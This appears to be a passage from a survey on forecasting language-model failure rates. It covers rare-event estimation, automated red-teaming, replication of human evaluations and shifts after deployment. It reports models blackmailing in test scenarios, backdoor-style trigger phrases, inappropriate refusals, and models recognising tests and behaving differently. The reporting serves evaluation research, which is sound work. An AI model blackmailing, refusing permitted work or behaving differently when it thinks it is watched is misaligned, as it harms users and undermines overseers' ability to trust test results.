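The importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the target token more likely, then give each input less weight the more the search favoured it. The alternative, activation extrapolation, does not need to find such inputs. One version splits the model's internal activation for each input into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so it can combine every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of these would produce the target token.

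Importance sampling gave the better estimates, but ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives a reason to keep studying the alternative. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can work backwards from. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate its probability as zero. Yet the probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A model that misbehaves only after a secret trigger phrase would be similarly hard to catch by searching for the phrase.

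Estimates of zero were already a problem in the simple experiments. Wu and Hilton adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which evaluators of a real model wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods without this adjustment and proposed another one, based on a technique called multilevel splitting. It divides one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

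$$
P(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(s\ge L_k \mid s\ge L_{k-1}).
$$

Here $s$ measures how close an activation comes to producing the target token, the levels $L_k$ rise in steps, and $L_0$ is low enough that every activation exceeds it. The method starts with a set of typical activations, keeps those that pass the first level, copies them with small random changes, and repeats the process at the next level. If one in ten activations passes each of eight levels, the estimated probability is $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million.

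The best method depended on how much each kind of error mattered. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, multilevel splitting beat recombining activations for two of the three models and nearly tied with it for the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombining activations could do better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it, though its overestimates could be a problem for one who has to investigate every alarm.

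These experiments differ greatly from real chatbot use. Real prompts are not sequences of independent random tokens, and a company worried about a single token could block it with a filter, as ARC points out.

### Searching for ordinary prompts that cause failures

Evaluators cannot use any of these methods to find the kinds of prompt missing from a test. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for them directly. The method looks for categories of ordinary prompts that break a model, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Most automated attacks instead look for one exact prompt, often a strange one that no user would type.

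One language model proposes categories and another writes realistic prompts within each. The researchers trained both models on public collections of real prompts. The tested model answers the prompts, and a grading model scores how badly each answer violates a principle such as "The assistant should not be racist." A filter reduces the score of prompts that openly ask for bad behaviour. The category's score is based on the average over its prompts, so a category scores highly only if many different prompts in it lead to violations.

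The researchers tried two ways to improve on random guessing. First, they used reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories, rewarding it for high-scoring categories. Second, they kept a list of the worst individual prompts so far and had a language model describe what they had in common. The program then tested new prompts from this category and related ones, updated the list, and repeated these steps. Both methods did better than trying categories at random, and the second usually found bad categories faster than the first.

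Rahn and colleagues tested seven models on 12 principles. One model answered a student's question about future technology by predicting that AI would rule humanity. Such answers were much more likely when the question was in Chinese and asked for a chronological list. Few human testers would think to try that combination.

The search finds failures but doesn't estimate how often users will see them, which also depends on how common the category is. The company should remeasure the category's failure rate on new prompts, because the search favours categories that looked bad partly by chance. If 1,000 categories each had a true failure rate of 10% and the search tried ten prompts in each, there would be an 80% chance that at least one category showed five or more failures. A search guided by an automated grader will also tend to find prompts on which the grader is wrong.

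### What each method assumes and costs

| Method | Main assumption | What it needs | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the worst prompts | The test includes every important kind of prompt, and the line stays straight | Output probabilities, or hundreds of answers per prompt | Mostly synthetic prompts, with deployments up to about 900 times the size of the test |
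| Importance sampling over answers | The unsafe model fails in the same ways as the original | Access to the model's internals, and 500 to 1,000 answers per prompt | Five small models, with harmful requests and a few questions that invite flattery or invented facts |
| Mixing with a less safe model | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line | A second version of the model, and next-token scores from both | One small model and 200 harmful requests |
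| Low probability estimation | Evaluators can specify the input distribution exactly | Access to the model's internals, and about 65,000 runs | Models with up to four layers and outputs of one token |
| Search over categories | The proposed categories resemble real use, and the grader is right | Only the model's answers, plus several helper models | Seven models and 12 principles |

Outside evaluators often see only a model's answers, which limits them to repeated sampling and the search over categories. Developers can use all five methods, and some would work well together. For example, a search could find a weak category, importance sampling could estimate the elicitation probabilities within it, and records of real use could show the category's share of traffic.

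All of the accuracy checks described here used simulated deployments or very large samples from the same test. Checking an estimate against real use would be much harder. If a model is forecast to fail once in ten million conversations, the company would have to grade about 30 million real conversations to expect three failures, and false alarms would far outnumber the real failures even with a very accurate grader.

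## What replication checks establish

A company can compare a test with real use only after it has released the model, and for rare failures it may never collect enough conversations to do so. It can repeat the test before release, with fewer resources. How much a repeat shows depends on what changes between the two runs, because comparing them cannot reveal an error they share.

### Five ways to repeat a test

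When raters judge a sample of a model's answers, the error in the estimated failure rate has five parts:

$$
\hat r-r=e_{\text{attention}}+e_{\text{raters}}+e_{\text{outputs}}+e_{\text{prompts}}+e_{\text{procedure}}.
$$

Raters' attention varies from day to day, so $e_{\text{attention}}$ changes even when the same people judge the same answers again. The errors from raters, outputs and prompts depend on which ones happened to be sampled. The procedure error comes from decisions the team made for the whole test, such as where to look for prompts and raters, what to ask the raters, and how to turn their ratings into a result.

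If a repeat keeps one of these the same, the error from it cancels out of the difference between the two results. In the following example, the five errors are independent and have standard deviations of 1, 4, 2, 3 and 5 percentage points, in the order they appear in the formula.

| Repeat | Errors that change | Standard deviation of the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same raters judge the same outputs again | Attention | 1.4 |
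| New raters judge the same outputs | Attention, raters | 5.8 |
| Same raters judge new outputs to the same prompts | Attention, outputs | 3.2 |
| Same raters judge outputs to new prompts from the same source | Attention, outputs, prompts | 5.3 |
| A new team uses its own procedure | All five | 10.5 |

A company that only asked the same raters again would usually get two results within 3 points of each other. It might conclude that its estimate was accurate to a point or two, when the typical error is 7.4 points. Raters may also remember their earlier answers, which would bring the two results even closer.

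A replication by a new team using its own procedure tests the most, but if its result differs, nobody can tell which of the five changes caused the difference. Narrower replications, which change fewer things, help identify the cause.

### How often a significant result repeats

If a new model wins 272 of 500 comparisons with an old one, or 54.4%, its lead is barely significant at the 5% level. Even if 54.4% is exactly the true rate, a second study with 500 new comparisons is about as likely to come out below that figure as above it, so it has only about a 50% chance of being significant.

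More generally, let $\delta$ be the true difference divided by its standard error. The chance that a study finds a significant difference in the right direction is

$$
P(\text{significant})=\Phi(\delta-1.96),
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A true difference equal to a just significant estimate has $\delta=1.96$, which gives $\Phi(0)=0.5$. If the original p-value was 0.01 and the estimate was exactly right, the chance is 73%, and for a p-value of 0.001 it is 91%. To have an 80% chance of confirming a just significant result, the second study needs about twice as many comparisons as the original.

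The real chance that a repeat will also find a significant difference is often lower, because people are more likely to report a difference when it is significant. If the new model's true win rate were only 52%, a study of 500 comparisons would find a significant lead about 15% of the time, and each of those results would overestimate the lead. An identical repeat would again have about a 15% chance of finding a significant lead.

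Comparing the two estimates is better than checking whether both are significant. If the new model wins 260 of 500 comparisons in the second study, or 52%, its lead there is not significant. But the two win rates differ by 2.4 points, less than the 3.2-point standard error of that difference. The studies are consistent, and together they give a win rate of 53.2%, which is still significant, though only narrowly.

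### Agreement between two wrong results

Two studies can also agree because they have the same bias. Suppose a model fails in 2% of real conversations but on 8% of the prompts in a public collection. If two companies each test it on 1,000 prompts from that collection, their results will be within 2.4 points of each other 95% of the time, and both will be about four times the real rate. Larger samples would make them agree even more closely. The same can happen with two panels of raters from one crowdworking site if people there tend to prefer flattering answers.

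Even different methods can be wrong about the same behavior. For example, OpenAI's replay of real conversations and its test with hard prompts were both wrong about sexual content in GPT-5.2's replies.

### Stable rankings in machine translation

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2024) studied how often repeating an evaluation would produce the same ranking of several systems. They used translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and a formula turned these into a score. Three raters, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, judged every document.

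Their measure, stable ranking probability, considers pairs of studies that follow the same design. A pair counts as stable if every difference that is significant in one study has the same direction in the other, whether or not it is significant there. For a set $E$ of studies,

$$
\mathrm{SRP}(E)=\frac{\text{number of ordered pairs }(e_1,e_2)\text{ that are stable}}{\text{number of ordered pairs in }E}.
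$$

Riley and colleagues also tried requiring significance in both studies, but the result was almost always near zero, as expected from the 50% chance above. If a study found ten independent differences that were just significant, and all the estimates were right, a repeat would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding all ten significant and a 78% chance of finding all ten in the same direction.

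To compare designs, the researchers simulated smaller studies by repeatedly choosing subsets of the ratings, usually 250 times for each design and number of documents. Grouping, where one rater judges every system's translation of a document, helped most. For German, it made rankings about twice as stable as when the simulation assigned translations to raters without any such rule. Without grouping, a lenient rater may happen to get most of one system's translations and raise its score. Giving each rater an equal number of translations from every system, but from different documents, also helped, though generally less.

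The results on balancing the workload conflicted. For German, rankings were more stable when all raters did the same amount of work, but for Chinese they were more stable when a few raters did most of it. Riley and colleagues point out that the Chinese raters agreed more than the German raters about the overall ranking, but less about individual documents. Chinese raters who each saw many documents would therefore reach similar rankings. They still recommend equal workloads, which only the German dataset directly supports, together with training to make raters more consistent.

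With a fixed number of ratings, rating each translation once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. Adjusting for each rater's average and spread also helped, especially in studies that ignored the other recommendations. Later simulations by Pandita and colleagues showed that the advice about single ratings does not apply to every measure.

Stable ranking probability has two weaknesses as a check. First, a study too small to find any significant difference counts as perfectly stable, because there is no finding for a repeat to contradict. This hardly affected the translation data, where some systems were so much better than others that almost every simulated study found a significant difference. Second, the simulated studies had a lot in common. They all used the same translations and drew raters from the same small pool, and both studies in a pair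 used the same documents except in the comparison of one and two ratings. Riley and colleagues accept that a design could make a ranking more stable and still bias it away from the true one.

### How many published evaluations could be repeated

Researchers can simulate repeats of a study from one dataset, but to run a real repeat they need the details of the original study. The ReproHum project set out to have several laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language software, such as programs that write summaries. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) began with 177 papers from two leading publications. They removed papers with no suitable human evaluation and those whose evaluations would cost too much to repeat or need specialists such as doctors, which left 116.

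Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers gave enough public information for a repeat. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers, and the kind of people they were was unclear in 37. The team wrote to each paper's authors and received replies for 39% of the papers. Many of those who replied no longer had the files, most often because they had left the university where they did the work. The team ended up with complete information on 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116.

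*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) checked its 5% estimate on 20 randomly chosen papers. Only one provided both the texts that raters judged and the form they filled in. That is again 5%, but the 95% Wilson interval for such a small sample runs from 1% to 24%.

Belz and colleagues chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five of them while preparing. Thomson, Reiter and Belz, in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, later reported flaws in every experiment they had selected. Some of the original researchers had loaded the wrong system's outputs for the raters to judge, excluded participants without a rule, or published incorrect numbers. An exact repeat of such an experiment might reproduce the error, so the team decided to correct and standardise each experiment before having two laboratories run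 it. This is a better test of the design, but agreement between the two new studies does not show whether the published result was right.

Reporting is still poor in more recent work. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer texts written by language models. Only about half included the guidelines for raters or justified the qualities they asked raters to judge, and very few calculated how large a sample they needed. These figures are generous because the review gave credit for even incomplete information.

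### How far the repeated results agreed

In the early repeats that Belz and colleagues reviewed in 2023, no experiment kept the same ranking of systems on every quality it measured. The latest results, from eight repeats of six experiments, are better (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*).

They measure agreement between scores with CV\*, the spread of the scores as a percentage of their mean, adjusted for the small number of studies. They call values up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and higher values poor.

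| What raters judged | Raters in the original and each repeat | Pairs of systems in the same order as the original | CV\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries in another language were | 7, 7 | 6 of 6 | 1.1 |
| Which of two texts was closer in meaning to the original | unknown, 120, 120 | 6 of 6 in both repeats | 4.1 |
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5, 5 | 3 of 3 | 25.9 |
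| Whether a change of style had preserved the meaning | 6, 6 | 6 of 15 | 29.9 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4, 4, 4 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other | 33.9 |
| Whether scientific definitions contained errors | 2, 2 | 1 of 3 | 58.7 |

The full ranking was the same in five of the eight repeats. But these experiments are probably better than average, because the project could only include those whose authors had kept good records and were willing to help.

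New raters can reproduce a ranking without reproducing the scores behind it. In the readability experiment, the original raters gave average scores of 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08 out of 5 to questions from three sources, while the new raters gave 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14. The order is the same, but with a pass mark of 4, all three sources would have passed with the original raters and only one with the new ones. A company that tests whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit has the same problem, even if its comparisons between models are reliable.

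The experiment on scientific definitions had only two raters in both the original and the repeat. In the original, both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from the three systems. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large difference between the systems had almost disappeared. For the overall quality of summaries, the two repeats gave opposite results about which of two systems was better. But the gap in average rank fell from 0.19 in the original to 0.06 and 0.03 in the repeats, which suggests that the systems are about equally good and that the original overstated the difference.

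Where studies disagreed, Belz and colleagues had several language models do the rating as well. On the scientific definitions, the models ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters, so Belz and colleagues consider the original result more likely to be correct. This is weaker support than the number of models suggests, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

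Across all the project's results from 2023 to 2025, evaluations with more raters tended to have more repeatable results. In 13 of the 14 cases with at least seven raters, CV\* was below 23. The average CV\* was 16 when raters chose between texts and 23 when they scored each text separately. Neither pattern proves a cause. Researchers may give large groups of raters the easier tasks, and one experiment with only three raters had a CV\* of 2.8.

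CV\* would be a poor measure for rare failures. If one team finds one failure in 1,000 conversations and another finds two, CV\* is about 66, although the results are consistent. Verdicts in words are not much better. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes four teams that repeated the same paper and found similarly large deviations from its results, but only one called the repeat unsuccessful. Loakman and Lin (2024) concluded in *ReproHum #0087-01* that their repeat of a test of fact-checking explanations supported the original findings. They also gave the scores behind that verdict, which readers need to apply their own standard.

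### Repeating a search by red-team testers

ReproHum repeats studies that use human raters, but none of its experiments gave a red-team exercise to a fresh group of testers. Anthropic's private and public tests of its classifiers came close to doing so, but the system and the questions changed between them. Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran a published attack study, but they repeated the requests to a model rather than a search for attacks by human testers.

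A company could get such a repeat at little extra cost by dividing its testers at random into two groups that do not communicate. If one group finds $n_1$ types of failure, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ types are in both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

$$
\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.
$$

When two groups of red-team testers separately test the same model, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many types of failure there are. The estimate is the length of one group's list multiplied by the length of the other's, divided by the number of types on both. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations by marking and recapturing animals. If one group lists 13 types, the other lists 12, and 6 are on both lists, the estimate is 26. The groups have found 19 between them, so about seven remain. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will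 find the easy failures, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models, so a new team checked each company's models using its own procedure. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025), published the same day, describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies included their own models for comparison.

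Anthropic mainly had one version of Claude play the user in long simulated conversations and another Claude model score the results. In most of these tests, o3 behaved as well as the Claude models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI had already found internally that its reasoning models, such as o3, did well, and saw Anthropic's results as confirmation. These results are useful support for the general pattern because Anthropic used its own prompts and graders, but neither company was aiming for an exact comparison.

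The two sets of results differ on which models refuse more often. Bowman and colleagues found that o3 refused requests inappropriately in about 4% of conversations, more than any other model, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often. Anthropic's prompts described extreme situations, while OpenAI's were factual questions that the models had to answer without browsing the web. Both results may be correct for their own prompts, but neither shows which model would refuse more often in ordinary use.

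Some conclusions changed even when the same company used a different method. Anthropic also ran a second automated tester 50 times on each model. This tester chose its own topics and mostly tried short exchanges. In this test, o3 was no better than the Claude models.

Each company had also built some tests around its own models' weaknesses. Anthropic had designed its scenarios about blackmail and similar behaviour with Claude's known problems in mind. OpenAI replayed conversations in which human testers had made its own models break their instructions, and the Claude models did very well on them. OpenAI had expected this because the testers had been looking for weaknesses in its models, and Claude may have different ones.

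Technical problems affected the comparisons too. Anthropic gave models tools through a text format it had developed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of all conversations. OpenAI found that mistakes by its automated grader had made the Claude models look worse than o3 in one jailbreak test, when they were about equal.

The blackmail scenario shows why repeated runs matter. In a version adapted for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 blackmailed someone in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. A tester who ran the scenario once would have had a 91% chance of missing o3's blackmail, and one who ran it ten times a 39% chance. Bowman and colleagues treat these results as proof that the behaviour can occur, and advise against using them to rank the models.

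The exercise could not show how often any of this happened to users. Both companies tested the models through the interface for software developers, without the extra instructions and filters of products such as ChatGPT, and each relaxed some safeguards for the other. Anthropic's researchers say their main scores came from a "fairly arbitrary set of 250 seed prompts" and that the absolute values are not meaningful. OpenAI likewise warns against treating results from deliberately difficult tests as representative of real-world misbehaviour. Anthropic took some reassurance from evidence outside the tests, namely that the models had already been in use for some time.

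A second team can therefore confirm that a model has a weakness without showing how much it matters in use.

| Check | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same raters judge the same outputs again | Each rater applies a consistent standard | Whether other people would apply the same standard |
| New raters judge the same outputs | The result does not depend on who was on the panel | Whether the pool of raters resembles the people whose judgement matters |
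| New outputs to the same prompts | The result is not an accident of the model's randomness | Whether the model would do the same with other prompts |
| New prompts from the same source | The result holds for prompts of this kind | Whether users send such prompts, and what happens with kinds that the source lacks |
| A second group of red-team testers finds mostly the same failures | Testers like these have found most of what they can find | What testers with other skills, languages or more time would find |
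| A new team uses its own procedure | The conclusion does not depend on one team's choices | Errors that both teams share, and how often the failure occurs in real use |

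## When users, models and testers change

In the notation of the first section, a test estimates the failure rate for one input distribution $D$, one model $M$ and one grader $F$. Evaluators who use the result as a forecast assume that all three will stay the same after release, or that changes will hardly matter. But people find new uses for a chatbot, companies update it without renaming it, and the raters and programs that judge it change too. Even if all three stay the same, the forecast can fail if the model recognises a test and behaves differently during it.

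### Change of mix and change of behaviour

A company whose failure rate rises will want to know whether its users or its model changed. Divide the conversations into kinds, and let $W_k$ be the old share of kind $k$ and $r_k$ its old failure rate, with $W'_k$ and $r'_k$ for the new values. The change in the overall rate is the sum of two parts:

$$
r'-r=\underbrace{\sum_k (W'_k-W_k)\,r_k}_{\text{change of mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_k W'_k\,(r'_k-r_k)}_{\text{change of behaviour}}.
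$$

Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations about medicines and in 0.01% of all others. Conversations about medicines then grow from 2% to 6% of traffic.

| | Before | After, same model | After, improved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations about medicines | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Failure rate in those conversations | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Failure rate in all others | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
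| Failures per 100,000 conversations | 29.8 | 69.4 | 39.4 |

With the same model, the failure rate more than doubles solely because the mix changes. In the last column, the company has also released a new model that fails half as often on medicines. Users still see more failures than before, because the change in mix adds 39.6 failures per 100,000 and the new model removes only 30. Anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the new model was worse.

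The size of each part depends on a convention. The formula calculates the effect of the change in mix using the old failure rates, and the effect of the change in behaviour using the new shares. If we use the new failure rates and the old shares instead, the mix adds 19.6 and the better behaviour removes 10. Both versions add up to 9.6, but the first makes the improvement in behaviour look three times as large, so a company should say which one it used.

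### Variation while one model is in service

Williams and colleagues used weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT to compare changes during one model's deployment with changes from one model to the next. Median variation was larger within a deployment than between successive deployments. Above the 75th percentile, variation was larger between deployments, so the largest changes came with new models.

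This comparison does not show that users caused the variation, because OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments while each model was in service. Williams and colleagues could not separate the effects of these changes from the effects of changes in use.

Chance probably contributes too. The study's roughly 200,000 GPT-5 conversations cover about 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from this sample, a kind of misbehaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would appear once or twice in an average week, and its measured rate could easily double or halve by chance.

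One way to isolate the effect of changes in users would be to replay each week's conversations with a single frozen model and frozen instructions. Any variation beyond chance would then come from the conversations. Williams and colleagues list world events, new applications and the time of year among the things that could change them. For their forecasts, they used old conversations from a long period, which gives broader coverage and some protection against seasonal effects. They now suspect that the most recent traffic would have worked better.

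### Users who learn

People also change what they type depending on how the model responds. They rephrase requests that it refused, give it harder tasks once it has handled easy ones, and tell others what worked. This matters most for attacks. In Anthropic's public challenge, four of 339 participants got past every question, and each had to find a method. If one of them had published their method, the next attacker would only have needed to copy it.

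In the invented service from the first section, attacks make up 0.1% of prompts and succeed 30% of the time, so they cause 30 failures per 100,000 conversations. Suppose somebody posts a method that works 90% of the time, every attacker adopts it, and the publicity triples the number of attackers. Attacks now cause 270 failures per 100,000 conversations, even though the model hasn't changed.

The formula would attribute about 60 of the extra 240 failures to the mix and 180 to a change of behaviour, because the failure rate among attacks rose from 30% to 90%. The label "change of behaviour" is misleading here, because the model would have failed just as often on the new prompts a month earlier, when nobody was sending them. If the company had treated attacks with the published method as a separate kind, the whole increase would have counted as a change of mix. What the formula counts as a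 change of behaviour can therefore be a change in the prompts within a kind. Only a test with fixed prompts can show whether the model itself has changed.

### Models that change under the same name

In an early and widely cited comparison, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and it became less willing to answer sensitive questions. GPT-3.5 got better at the prime number task over the same period.

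A change in how GPT-4 tends to answer could produce the June result as easily as a loss of mathematical ability, because a model that gives the same answer every time scores 50% on a test where half the numbers are prime. Chen and colleagues found signs that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which they consider a common factor behind many of the changes. The cause of the fall hardly matters to someone who relied on that exact question. To show a loss of ability, researchers would need to ask the question in several other ways and find that the model fails on all of them.

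Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a more drastic change under a single model name. They studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusions or conspiracy theories. Another language model played the user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 opening messages, and graders scored bad behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, and good behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. In an earlier run of the same benchmark, in August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. The testers in that run reached the model through the API, the interface for software developers. In October, Kirgis and colleagues used the same model name and found far more good behaviour than bad.

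Fourteen conversations are few, but chance is an unlikely explanation for such a large reversal. A difference in procedure between the two runs is also less likely because GPT-4o's results stayed about the same. The tests used the name gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI can point to a newer version. A result remains valid for the version tested, and GPT-4o was stable over the same period, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that such changes make safety testing "practically for naught". But a result for a name that can refer to several versions is of little use without a date.

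A model's behaviour can change even when the company didn't intend to update anything. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. The first began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long conversations. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third sometimes caused the software that selects each token to discard the most probable one.

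Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Small samples could also have missed them. When the first fault affected 0.8% of requests, a random sample of 100 had a 45% chance of including no affected requests. On Google Cloud, the same fault affected fewer than 4 requests in a million, so an evaluator who tested Claude there would almost certainly have missed it.

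The faults also show why the unit of measurement matters. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Once that happened, their later messages were likely to go there too. A rate per request would have made the problem look small and evenly spread, even though some users had a much worse product than others.

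### Changes to prompts, tools, memory and reasoning

The failure rate depends on the whole product, including the system prompt, filters, tools and memory around the model. Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT's chat interface with the API version that OpenAI provides for studying it. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 showed more bad behaviour in the chat interface, but the difference was smaller. So no single correction would turn API results into results for users. Testing only through the API would also have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to ChatGPT-5, because it made the older model look worse and the newer one look better.

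A new system prompt becomes part of every conversation, so it can change the elicitation probability of any prompt. Testers can usually measure the change by repeating the old test with the new system prompt. A new tool is harder to test because it lets the model do things that were impossible in the old test. For example, calculator hacking could not happen in a version of ChatGPT without a browser.

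If a chatbot can recall earlier conversations, a test that starts each conversation with no history also stops resembling ordinary use. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats to keep memory out of their tests, and they suspect that memory makes chatbots more likely to reinforce delusions.

Whether a model reasons before it answers can matter just as much. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can run with reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, and looked worse only at 90%. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

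Businesses often shorten or switch off a model's reasoning to save time and money. A company could test a model with reasoning on, find nothing wrong, and sell it to a customer who turns reasoning off. Kaplan caused the harm deliberately in small models, so his results do not show how often it happens in commercial products. They are still a good reason to test every setting customers can choose.

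| What changes | Problem with the old result | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of conversations | It uses outdated shares | Reweight it, and add prompts for kinds of use that the test lacked |
| The system prompt or filters | The model now sees different instructions, or users see different answers | Repeat the same prompts in the new product |
| Tools | It contains no evidence about the new actions | Write or collect prompts that need the tool |
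| Memory | The test conversations had no history | Test with realistic histories |
| The model or its reasoning setting | Any elicitation probability may have changed | Repeat the same prompts at every setting in use |
| Attack methods | Testers did not know the new method | Try the method and variations on it |
| Raters or graders | Old and new scores follow different standards | Have the new judges score some of the old answers |

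### Changes in the people and programs that judge

Online panels of raters can change without the evaluator noticing. For example, some raters may start pasting the questions into a chatbot and submitting its ratings as their own. Suppose people would call 30% of the tested model's answers unsafe and the chatbot would call 10% unsafe. If a fifth of the raters use the chatbot, the panel will rate 26% of the answers unsafe. If half use it a year later, the figure will be 20%. The tested model will appear to have become safer, even though its answers and people's opinions of them haven't changed.

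Checking whether raters agree with one another may not reveal that some of them secretly use a chatbot. In the delusion study, the two human graders' scores for each behaviour correlated at only 0.41, and each human agreed more closely with GPT-5, which graded the same conversations, than with the other human. On a task like that, a rater who secretly used a chatbot might look unusually reliable. A larger panel would not help if the share of such raters stayed the same. Raters who all use the same chatbot also add little independent information, so the panel provides less evidence than its size suggests.

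Repeat participants make it easier to detect a change in the model, provided that experience has not made them stricter or more tolerant. For example, with the rater variance of 0.02 from the earlier example and plenty of answers, suppose two panels of 100 people have nobody in common. The difference between their average scores then has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points from the choice of raters alone. If 60 people serve on both panels, the standard deviation falls to about 1.3 points. But when panels share members, their agreement is weaker evidence that a new group would agree. Practice also makes red-team testers more skilled, so a constant success rate from the same group may mean that the model has become harder to attack.

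Automated graders change as well. OpenAI altered its graders after publishing the GPT-5 system card, so Williams and colleagues had to recalculate GPT-5's scores on hard prompts before comparing them with those of later models. Human panels need an equivalent step. Each new panel can judge a few hundred old answers along with the new ones. If the last panel called 30% of the old answers unsafe and the new panel calls 24% unsafe, then, apart from chance, the 6-point difference comes from the change of panel, and evaluators can allow for it when they compare models.

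### Whether a model can tell a test from real use

The error from a recognised test is the product of two factors. Let $a_{\text{test}}$ be the share of test conversations that the model takes for a test and $a_{\text{use}}$ the share of real conversations that it takes for one. Let $p_{\text{aware}}$ and $p_{\text{unaware}}$ be its failure rates when it does and does not think so. If the prompts are otherwise equivalent,

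$$
r_{\text{use}}-r_{\text{test}}=(a_{\text{test}}-a_{\text{use}})\times(p_{\text{unaware}}-p_{\text{aware}}).
$$

The first factor measures how well the model can distinguish tests from real use, and the second measures how much its behavior changes when it classifies its situation as a test. If either is zero, the test is unbiased, because the model either can't tell the two settings apart or behaves the same in both.

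Williams and colleagues measured the first factor in three ways for GPT-5.2. They used the detector from the first section, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that sorted complete transcripts into tests and real use. They also used one monitor to search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), and another to search for metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody will oversee or score the work.

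| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. The detector relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

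The detector's 98.9% is probably higher than the share of tests that GPT-5.2 notices by itself, because the detector was asked directly and given the whole transcript. The rates in the second row may be too low, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. How far a test underestimates failures depends heavily on which figures are closer to the truth. Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 1% of the time otherwise. With the detector's figures, a test would measure a failure rate of 0.11% when the true rate in use was 0.95%. With the highest figures from the second row, it would measure 0.76% when the true rate was almost exactly 1%.

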